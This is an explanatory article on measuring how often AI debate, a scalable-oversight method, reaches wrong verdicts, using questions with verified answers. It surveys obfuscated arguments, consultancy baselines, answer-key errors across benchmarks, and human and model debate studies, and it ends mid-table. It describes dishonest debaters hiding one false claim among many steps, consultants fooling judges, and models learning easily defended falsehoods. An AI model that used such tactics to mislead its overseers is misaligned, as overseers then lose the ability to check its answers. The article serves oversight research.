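# Estimating how often AI debate reaches the wrong verdict, using questions with verified answers

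## Debate, obfuscated arguments and the error rate to be estimated

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge who is less capable or has less information than they do decides which side is right. The judge may be a person or another model. Researchers want the method mainly for training, where the verdict serves as the reward and a system learns to give the answers that win. If the judge is often wrong, the system would learn to give false answers that are easy to defend, so anyone who plans to rely on debate needs to know roughly how often the judge is wrong.

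The direct way to estimate how often debate reaches the wrong verdict is to hold debates on verified-answer questions, whose correct answers the experimenter knows independently of the debate, and count the wrong verdicts. Counting them is easy, but working out what the count implies for questions without known answers is much harder, largely because of a kind of false argument in which neither debater can find the mistake.

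### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and then a judge reads everything and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare every place in the world. Irving and colleagues picture the possible arguments and counterarguments as a tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about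 the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

Debate depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical question to be settled for each setting. Some theory supports the claim. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who assesses answers directly, without an opposing debater, can handle only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw, which real debaters can't do.

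The same paper contains an early measurement of a judge's error rate. Two programs debated which digit appeared in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. One debater was honest, and the other had to commit in advance to a false digit. The classifier was wrong on 40.6% of images when shown six random pixels and on 11.1% after debate, even though the dishonest debater got credit for an image if any of the nine false digits won. Irving and colleagues could calculate these rates because every MNIST image comes with its correct label. The judge was weaker than the debaters only because it couldn't see the whole image. They acknowledged that they had substituted this information gap for the capability gap that people ultimately care about, where the debaters are better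 at the task than the judge.

### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

A low error rate after a debate doesn't show that the debating helped, since the judge might have done as well after listening to one side. The usual control is consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the judge talk to a single expert, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer depending on a coin flip. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge got as much argument and quotation per round as two debaters would have supplied. The main remaining difference from debate was the lack of an opponent. They intended the set-up as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people score a model's outputs but may be unable to tell which are true.

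The coin flip forces the consultant to defend a false answer half the time, and a capable system that chose its own answer would presumably be wrong less often. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead used open consultancy, where the consultant writes its own answer and defends it. They regard this as the cleaner baseline, because forcing consultants to defend falsehoods can make consultancy look artificially bad. In their debates, a proposer likewise gives and defends an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which form of consultancy was used.

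### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on tests of the 2018 game with human debaters and judges. They had found and patched several ways for a dishonest debater to win, such as evasiveness and shifting definitions. They could not patch one other, which they named the obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed. Only a few flawed steps make the argument invalid, and it is so large that spot checks will probably miss them. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

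A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that an opponent would have found a mistake in the sound argument if there were one.

(The word has a second use in this literature. Michael and colleagues speak of debaters "obfuscating" when they keep relevant evidence from the judge. A debater who does that knows quite well what the judge is missing.)

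Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. The debate question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and the test returns "composite". To show that the test is reliable, the debater offers a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it returns "composite".

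The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none.

The honest debater knows from the test that one of those two claims must be false, but not which one. Anyone who could reliably answer that sort of question could factor the number by repeatedly halving the range and choosing the half that contains a factor. The smaller prime is below 2^1024, so about a thousand correct answers would identify it. Since factoring RSA-2048 is out of reach, the debater can't reliably identify the false claim.

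The dishonest debater now gives the same reply, saying that a step in the honest debater's primality proof is wrong but that they can't tell which one. Expanding the steps doesn't help the judge much, because following either argument leads to a small claim that one debater calls true and the other calls probably true. That claim is always true in the honest argument and almost always true in the dishonest one, so a judge who checks a few such claims will most likely see no difference.

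Taken literally, the first split has a flaw. Barnes and Christiano ask for an X that leaves both halves equally doubtful, but strictly no such X exists. When a number is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other is above. If X is smaller than the square root, the larger prime refutes the second claim; if X is larger, the smaller prime refutes the first. The honest debater gets through the first round but is stuck a round or so later, when the range to split no longer straddles the square root so conveniently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version without this flaw. The dishonest debater divides the whole range into many intervals, claims that none contains a factor, and divides any interval the opponent challenges into smaller ones.

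Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would really defeat debate, because the two arguments look too different. An honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. Judges could learn to recognize and distrust arguments of the second type. Barnes and Christiano were worried because they could find no similar way to tell the arguments apart in their physics debates.

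They also give a method from formal logic that a dishonest debater can use to hide one error among many claims. Suppose the debater must defend F, which is false. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, with even odds of being true, and asserts both A and "if A then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody can tell which. The debater then defends A using a new unsettled statement B, by asserting "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A", and defends "if A then F" in the same way using a third statement C. That makes four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, still with only one false, and a judge with time to check ten of them at random would catch it about 1% of the time.

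### Why a known answer helps

A researcher cannot count obfuscated arguments by reading transcripts, because a long, correct proof under dishonest attack produces the same transcript as an obfuscated argument. Both show a complicated argument, with one debater claiming that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it and the other claiming that the chance is too high. Interviewing the debaters afterwards would not help, since by definition neither can point to the error in an obfuscated argument. Checking every step would distinguish the two cases, but, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, it would require all the work that the debate was meant to save.

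Using questions with known answers avoids this problem. If the answer key (the recorded correct answers) lists "composite" and the judge's verdict is "prime", the experimenter can count the verdict as wrong without knowing which interval contains the factor.

The drawback is that the count combines errors with different causes. A wrong verdict may come from an obfuscated argument, an inattentive judge, an honest debater who overlooked the decisive quotation, or a mistake in the answer key. The count includes the errors that obfuscation caused on those questions but doesn't show what share of the total they make up. It also omits obfuscated arguments that the judge happened to reject, perhaps on a hunch.

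### Two ways to be wrong

The judge error rate is the share of debates in which the verdict disagrees with the true answer. If the debaters defend two fixed answers, one right and one wrong, this rate is enough, because choosing the wrong answer also means rejecting the right one. If they debate a single proposed answer, the judge can either accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). The overall error rate is then the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, weighted by the base rate, which is the share of debated answers that are wrong.

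Debate can wrongly accept and wrongly reject answers at very different rates. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing reasoning problems with verified answers, tests debate on 195 candidate answers, 58 of them right and 137 wrong. In the first of three runs, the debate system accepted 4 of the wrong answers (about 3%) and rejected 21 of the right ones (about 36%). The overall error rate of 12.8% describes neither rate well. A single judge model did worse on both, averaging 24.7 false acceptances and 27.7 false rejections per run. Debate used up to 25 calls per answer and the single judge used one, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra computation.

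For training, false acceptances are usually more harmful than false rejections. Elasky and colleagues write that false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. The 2018 proposal, *AI safety via debate*, made a similar distinction for questions too hard for the judge: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous".

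An obfuscated argument can lead to different errors, depending on what the judge does when neither side can show a mistake. A judge who accepts every argument that the opponent fails to refute will accept some obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects every long argument that nobody can check in full will avoid that error but will also reject long arguments that are correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out a subtler form of the second policy. In their protocol, the proposer splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent gives each a probability rather than having to find a false one. The proposer then has to pick out a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one subclaim in a hundred is false and nobody knows which, the opponent gives each a 1% chance of being false, and the proposer has almost nothing to dispute. They prove that an honest opponent can beat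 obfuscated arguments on average, with computing effort comparable to the proposer's. However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those that depend on small changes in the probabilities of their subclaims, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) therefore credits the protocol with avoiding obfuscation only for problems that split into sufficiently stable parts. In theory, then, one can trade false acceptances for false rejections, and an estimate that reports only their sum would hide the trade.

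### The rate one can measure and the rate one wants

Everything so far concerns the measured rate, which is the judge's error rate on questions with verified answers. People want to know the target rate, which is the error rate on the questions for which they would actually use debate. Nobody has an answer key for those questions. If they did, they could train on the key instead of using debate.

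In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs depends on the agent's answers being wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, and on the setting being able to tolerate that fraction. The fraction counts the trained agent's wrong answers rather than the judge's wrong verdicts, though systematic errors by the judge would increase it. The researchers use debate because no one can check the agent's outputs directly. They suggest comparing human judgement with the truth in fields like mathematics, but acknowledge that this evidence may not carry over to fields without checkable answers.

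In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained debaters on competition mathematics, largely because they could use the known answers to measure the result. They hope to use the method on "fuzzy" tasks such as judging writing or open-ended research. Elasky and colleagues describe transfer from code and logic to such tasks as a hypothesis.

Running ten thousand debates on mathematics problems would give a very precise error rate, but only for mathematics problems. We also can't assume that verified questions are free of obfuscated arguments, since whether RSA-2048 is composite is itself a question with a quickly checkable answer. We don't know whether obfuscated arguments are rarer on verified questions than on the questions that matter, and if so by how much.

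Someone making the estimate has to work in roughly this order:

1. Decide what counts as a wrong verdict and whether false acceptances and false rejections need separate figures. Name the uncheckable questions that debate would eventually have to settle.
2. Choose verified-answer questions that the judge cannot reliably answer alone, and check the answer key, since a wrong entry makes a correct verdict look like an error.
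3. Run the debates, and run consultancy with the same judge on the same questions.
4. Train the debaters to win and measure again, because untrained debaters may not yet have found the arguments that fool the judge.
5. Turn the verdicts into rates, with margins of error.
6. Judge how much commoner unfindable flaws are likely to be on the questions named in step 1, and adjust the figure, or the reliance one places on it, to match.

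## Choosing questions: how the answer is known and who can check it

A question set needs a trustworthy answer key, because errors in the key distort the judge's measured error rate. If one recorded answer in twenty is wrong, a perfect judge may appear to be wrong 5% of the time. The debaters must do better on the questions than the judge, since otherwise the judge has little to learn from them. The judge also shouldn't already know the answers, or there will be hardly any mistakes to count. The proposer must sometimes answer incorrectly, because otherwise the judge has no wrong answers to accept.

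The models should not have memorised the answers. Language models learn from web text, which includes many published questions with their solutions. A judge that remembers the answer will give the right verdict however poor the debate was, so debate will look more accurate than it is. A debater that remembers the answer but can't derive it will know its opponent is wrong without being able to find the error. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, so memorised answers could make a debate look obfuscated even when the question has a short solution.

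These requirements conflict. Hard questions leave more room for error and separate strong models from weak ones, but fewer people can check the answers.

### A passage that annotators have read

The easiest way to give debaters more information than the judge is to let them read a text that the judge can't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that earlier work on debate between language models had mostly used reading comprehension of this kind. The usual source is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories and magazine articles.

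To build *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read an article of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote ten questions with four options each. For each question, five annotators had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more seconds to answer. Another three or five read the whole article with no time limit, answered, and said whether the question had a single best answer. The recorded answer is the majority choice of these untimed readers and the writer.

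Pang and colleagues threw out 883 of 7,620 questions because they had no majority answer or because most readers found them ambiguous or unanswerable. They labelled a remaining question "hard" if most of the hurried annotators got it wrong, which was true of about half of the 6,737.

The key therefore shows which option most careful readers choose. Anyone who reads the article can check it. Pang and colleagues gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, and the majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time (89.1% on hard questions). Some of the mismatches must be mistakes by the new readers, so the share of wrong keys is probably below 6.5%, although this check would miss a misreading that most people share. Some keys are wrong. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how models handle long texts, reused 202 questions from the dataset and had to correct or delete some of them.

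Most of the questions need only short arguments, and a debater can often win by quoting the right paragraph. Even on the hard questions, readers said only 26% of the time that an answer required a third or more of the article. That figure is rough because readers agreed poorly with one another, but it is consistent with *L-Eval*, which found that a reader can answer most QuALITY questions from a few extracted paragraphs.

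The judge may well have memorised some of this material. Many of the stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and Pang and colleagues published the answers to all but the test portion. Kenton and colleagues ran a baseline that helps to detect memorisation, in which the judge answers the question without seeing the story or a debate. A judge who does well on this is remembering the story or guessing from the wording of the options, so hiding the story withholds little that the judge needs.

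The measured error rate also depends on which wrong answer is used. Kenton and colleagues cut each multiple-choice question to the correct option and one wrong option picked at random. A random wrong option is presumably easier to refute than the most tempting one, so this should lower the rate. Pang and colleagues asked their readers to name the best wrong option, and an experimenter who wants a harder test could use those answers, though the readers often disagreed.

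### Agreement among experts

Checking an answer key in graduate-level science takes more than patient reading. GPQA, by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the field answered it and commented. The writer then revised the question once, and another expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts also tried it, with unrestricted access to the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that these non-experts spent more than half an hour per question and were right only 34% of the time. Debate researchers became interested in GPQA because of this gap between experts and non-experts, which means a judge can read the whole question and still not know the answer.

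The validating experts agreed with the question writer only 65% of the time. Rein writes in a post on an NYU site that he and his colleagues read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74%. The other 26% could be bad questions, or good ones that the expert got wrong without noticing.

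Most people now use GPQA Diamond, a filtered subset of 198 questions. For each question, either both experts answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts got it wrong. The 65% figure often cited alongside Diamond describes the full collection before filtering. An expert can still pick the recorded option for a bad reason, so Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He guesses that the share is near the top of that range but says he has no measurement to support this.

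Rein discusses a physics question that shows how a flawed question can survive expert checking. It attributed to a quantum state a kind of operator that only quantum channels have, and one of its formulas was wrong. The first expert to check it still accepted the recorded answer afterwards, admitted to a careless mistake, and said a solver could have found the right option by elimination. In a debate, a critic could truthfully object to this question, and if the objection led the judge to reject the recorded answer, the experimenter would count the verdict as an error.

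GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, with experts earning almost $100 an hour. Humanity's Last Exam, a later collection meant to be harder, was checked more cheaply and with worse results. Its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of its chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

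### What saturation has done to GPQA

Leading models now answer nearly every GPQA Diamond question correctly. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page ranked 26 models above 90% in September 2026, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its main example of a saturated test, meaning one where scores can no longer rise meaningfully.

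How much this matters for debate depends on who picks the answers. Suppose the proposer gives its own answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. A model that scores 96.3% on 198 questions gets about seven wrong, so the experimenter has about seven chances to observe a false acceptance. A judge who accepts 35% of wrong answers would reject all seven about one time in twenty. Some of the seven may also be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

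If the experimenter instead assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, each of the 198 questions has a wrong answer to defend. The experimenter then needs a judge that can't already answer the questions reliably. Older and smaller models still qualify. On Vals AI's list, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 54% and the open model GPT OSS 20B scores 69%. (Guessing gives 25%, or 50% once the experimenter has cut the question to two options.) But the honest debater can answer almost every question easily, so the error rate is little evidence of how often debate fails on questions that are hard for the debaters.

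High scores also become harder to interpret. In the NYU post, Rein argues that once a model's score exceeds the share of questions with sound answer keys, further gains come from predicting the mistakes that question writers often make. A proposer with that skill would match the key while being wrong about the science.

GPQA remains useful for comparing a capability gap with an information gap between debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues used the same collection of questions for both, once as it stands and once giving only the debaters an article that explains the answer.

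Epoch AI describes traditional reasoning tests as text-only, easy to grade, and doable by human experts within hours. It suggests giving up at least one of these properties. Tests used to estimate a judge's error rate should keep easy grading, because without it there is no answer key to compare the verdicts with. The remaining options are questions with images, longer tasks, and problems that no expert has solved but whose solutions a program can check.

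### Matching a final answer

In competition mathematics, the recorded answer is usually a number or an expression, and a program compares it with the model's final line. Anyone can make that comparison, but checking that the recorded answer is correct requires solving the problem.

An answer key can contain many errors even when specialists prepare it, as FrontierMath shows. Its several hundred problems, which range from undergraduate to research level, are unpublished to guard against memorisation, but this also means that few outsiders can find mistakes. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that it believed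 most of the flags were correct. The corrected version changed 135 problems and dropped 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

The comparison can also fail when the recorded answer is right. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* distinguishes grading faults from ambiguous questions and wrong recorded answers, and gives the example of a grader that marks "$4.00" wrong because the recorded answer is "4". Correcting recorded answers won't fix grading faults, so someone also has to read the models' responses.

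Matching the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. Elasky and colleagues ran into this problem in pilot debates on mathematics. In one, about sharing out candy among 25 students, the proposer answered 300 and the critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different. In another, about an inequality for concave sequences, the proposer's final number was correct, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without verifying it. A judge could reasonably have rejected the second solution for its missing justification, yet that verdict would have counted as a false rejection under the answer key. Because of this problem, they left mathematics out of their main experiments and added it only in a later update. Anyone using final answers should at least tell the judge to decide whether the answer is right rather than whether the argument is good.

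### Running tests and comparing hidden outputs

For programming problems, the experimenter runs the proposed program on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. This takes seconds and needs no expert. Failing a fair test proves that the program is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still contain a mistake that those inputs didn't expose.

CodeContests+ is meant to narrow that gap. It pairs an existing collection of programming-competition problems with new tests written by language models. These pass more of the correct programs and fewer of the incorrect ones than the original tests. Elasky and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the problems and used 976 after removing those that timed out.

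They also used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches a hidden target, which leaves little room for dispute about the scoring. The judge can also test any proposed rule against the visible examples. The drawback is that the evaluation set has only 120 puzzles.

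The models of early 2026 still made many errors on both sets. On their own, the debaters solved 65–74% of the CodeContests+ programming problems, and the judges solved 52–65%. The gap was much larger on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. These rates leave about 45 wrong answers on ARC-AGI-2 and more than 250 on CodeContests+, while a leading model got seven wrong on GPQA Diamond.

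But tests can be badly wrong, and bad tests may harm debate more than consultancy. Elasky and colleagues found this with BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 Python tasks. In their earlier debates on it, judges accepted wrong answers 90% of the time, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed program. The researchers traced this to mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests. One task asks for a series of dates that includes "both start_date and end_date", which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but the test passes only programs that return nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the tests marked them wrong. Another test requires three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

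A good program can also fail a broken test. A critic who correctly predicts the failure can win points for an objection that has nothing to do with the program's quality. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to look for such objections.

Elasky and colleagues then audited the whole of BigCodeBench and flagged problems in 646 tasks, or 57%. Ambiguous descriptions were the most common fault. Language models did most of the flagging, so the percentage is approximate, but they independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly. The models looked for faulty tasks partly by reading debate transcripts, so an answer key repaired in this way is no longer wholly independent of debate. The researchers limited this risk by running every proposed new test on the original reference solution and rejecting any test it failed.

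### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms by fixed rules. Once someone has written the statement and the proof in the checker's formal language, anyone can rerun the check without understanding the mathematics. This method leaves less room for mistakes in the reasoning than any other way of knowing an answer. The remaining risk is a bad translation, because the checker can't test whether the formal statement means the same as the question in English. An expert still has to read the statement to confirm that, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

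In 2026 AI systems extended machine-checked proof to research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a test based on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which AI systems must answer in formal language. Epoch AI allows each system $300 of computation per problem and notes that the formal writing adds difficulty, since a system might find the right idea and fail to formalise it. In a debate experiment, whoever prepares the answer key would handle the formal writing, and the debaters could argue in ordinary English about a statement whose truth the proof checker had already settled.

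Such a key would suit the study of obfuscated arguments well, because research proofs can be very long and the answer is still certain. Half of the questions should ask about the negation of a proved statement, since a judge could otherwise score perfectly by always answering "true". Memorisation also becomes a problem again once someone publishes the proof. Experimenters could avoid this by holding the debate while the problem is still open, storing the verdict, and scoring it when a proof arrives. The scored verdicts would then cover only problems that somebody managed to solve, which are probably easier than the rest.

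Neither the nine question sets that Kenton and colleagues used nor those that Elasky and colleagues considered by name rely on machine-checked proofs.

### A selection in practice

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal list the question sets they tried for their 2026 experiments and what went wrong with each. They kept five of the twelve they name.

They dropped three benchmarks because the answer keys were unreliable: BigCodeBench, APPS (another programming set) and the mathematics collection Omni-MATH. They report that machine-generated keys were often wrong, which is especially harmful when the judge's whole task is to say "correct" or "incorrect". They dropped four more for saturation: the logic puzzles ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, the programming set HumanEval+, and the original ARC-AGI. They kept CodeContests+, ARC-AGI-2 and three sets of olympiad-style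 mathematics, OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO and AnswerBench-IMO. AnswerBench-IMO also had poor labels, but they repaired them.

They describe the saturated sets as saturated "up to label accuracy", meaning that the models missed only roughly the share of questions with wrong keys. The two reasons for dropping a set are therefore connected. In a set of 1,000 questions with 30 wrong keys, a model that truly solves 98% makes 20 real mistakes, and the wrong keys add about 30 false ones, so most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. If the model solves only 70%, the same 30 wrong keys matter little beside 300 real mistakes. A key that is good enough for a weak proposer can therefore be useless for a strong one.

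For the same reason, a list like this goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the research-level tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. A proposer that strong would probably give few wrong answers on the older puzzles. An experimenter can get more wrong answers by using weaker debaters, but the experiment then measures debates between models less capable than the ones people want to supervise.

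The table compares the kinds of question on these requirements, with the length of argument that each one typically needs.

| How the answer is known | Trust in the key, and who can check it | Debaters better than the judge | Room for error | Memorised answers | Argument needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators read a passage (QuALITY) | Good; any patient reader | Yes, while the passage stays hidden | Ample if the judge can't guess or recall the story | Possible; stories and most answers are public | Usually a few quotations |
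| Experts agree (GPQA Diamond) | Fairly good; specialists only | Only with a much weaker judge | About seven wrong answers from a leading model | Likely; questions are public | Several steps of technical reasoning |
| Final answer matches (competition mathematics) | Varies widely; someone who can solve the problem | Yes, on the hardest sets | Shrinking fast | Likely for published contests, less so for unpublished problems | A full derivation, which the key ignores |
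| Program passes tests (CodeContests+) | As good as the tests; anyone can run them | By about 9 to 13 points in early 2026 | A quarter to a third of answers wrong in early 2026 | Possible; problems come from public contests | One failing input to refute; much more to show correctness |
| Output matches a hidden grid (ARC-AGI-2) | Good; anyone can compare the grids | By about 32 to 50 points in early 2026 | Nearly 40% wrong in early 2026, but only 120 puzzles | Possible; puzzles are public | A short rule and a check against the examples |
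| Proof checker accepts a proof | Very good; anyone can rerun it, but an expert must check the translation | Likely on research problems | Probably ample on research problems | None if the debate comes before the proof | Often very long |

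## Debates over a passage the judge cannot read

Researchers have tested debate on reading comprehension for longer than on any other task. The judge cannot read the text, which is usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, and sees only a question, one right and one wrong answer, and what the debaters write. Each debater defends one answer and may quote short passages from the story as evidence.

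The judge needs some assurance that these passages are real. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a quotation tool. A debater puts tags around a quotation, and a program checks whether it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. Without such a tool, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the honest debater could only contradict it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the model judge became less accurate.

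The tool confirms that the words occur in the story but not that they mean what the debater says. If a debater quotes a sarcastic remark as if it were sincere, the opponent has to supply the context.

Model judges may also ignore the labels. Khan and colleagues found that, with their first prompts, the judge accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They discovered this by changing the labels in finished transcripts and seeing whether the verdicts changed. Anyone who repeats the experiment can easily run the same check.

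### What the hidden story stands in for

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls reading comprehension a "proxy setting" for expertise. The judge plays the non-expert, and someone who has read the story plays the expert. If debate brings the judge's accuracy close to the expert's, that is some evidence that debate could help people supervise systems that know more than they do.

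Khan and colleagues first tried a capability gap between debaters and judge. GPT-4 debated general-knowledge questions before a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak to weigh the arguments. They then gave the debaters an information advantage instead, by hiding a story from the judge. This let them use their best model, GPT-4-Turbo, as both debater and judge, and the judge had to rely on the debate to learn the answer.

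This set-up leaves out any difference in reasoning ability. A judge who is shown the right paragraph of a short story will usually understand it, but may not understand the right line of a hard proof. The judges also rarely had prior opinions to overcome. In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

### Short debates that did not help

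The first two studies to hold debates on QuALITY questions found no benefit. For the earlier one, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story, so the passage was only partly hidden.

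In roughly half of the questions, the wrong option met both of the researchers' tests for a tempting one. On these questions, judges who saw only the story were right 68.0% of the time, those who also saw the quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and those who saw the quotations and the arguments were right 71.7% of the time. The quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

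The writers in the first study had never seen each other's arguments, so rebuttals might have helped. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better-performing half of a pool of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. After reading both rounds, the judges were right 72.2% of the time, were wrong 20.7% and abstained 7.1%. With the quotations but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

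When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining, wrong verdicts fell to between 13% and 14% with or without arguments. Right verdicts fell too, because the judges answered fewer questions. An error rate from judges who may abstain therefore means little without the abstention rate.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

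Judges reached the wrong verdict in 16% of 154 debates and 26% of 96 consultancies. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and remained so after the researchers allowed for differences between judges. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

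The 16% error rate depends on the judges and the questions as well as on debate itself. The top two judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 debates, so a different group of judges could have produced quite a different rate. Some questions were also faulty or arguable. From the debaters' ratings of the questions, the researchers estimated that even an excellent judge would score only about 92.5%, which would account for nearly half of the errors. But when they reviewed the wrong verdicts, they blamed a bad question for only 13% of them. The 92.5% estimate is probably too low, because judges had to pick the answer that the question's author intended, and one can often guess that even when the question is flawed.

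Judges' confidence only partly predicted whether they were right. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were still wrong 12% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 studies didn't: their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't skim the story. Later results make the first two less likely. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. Samuel Arnesen's team found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that judges did as well after one turn as after two. The hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation, though the studies also used different debaters and judges.

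### Persuasive models as debaters

Khan and colleagues found that debate between models helped judges, which Michael and colleagues had not found. GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides over three rounds, and each argument was about 100 words long. For each argument it wrote 16 drafts, and a second copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also served as a judge.

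| What the judge saw | Model judge right | Human judges right |
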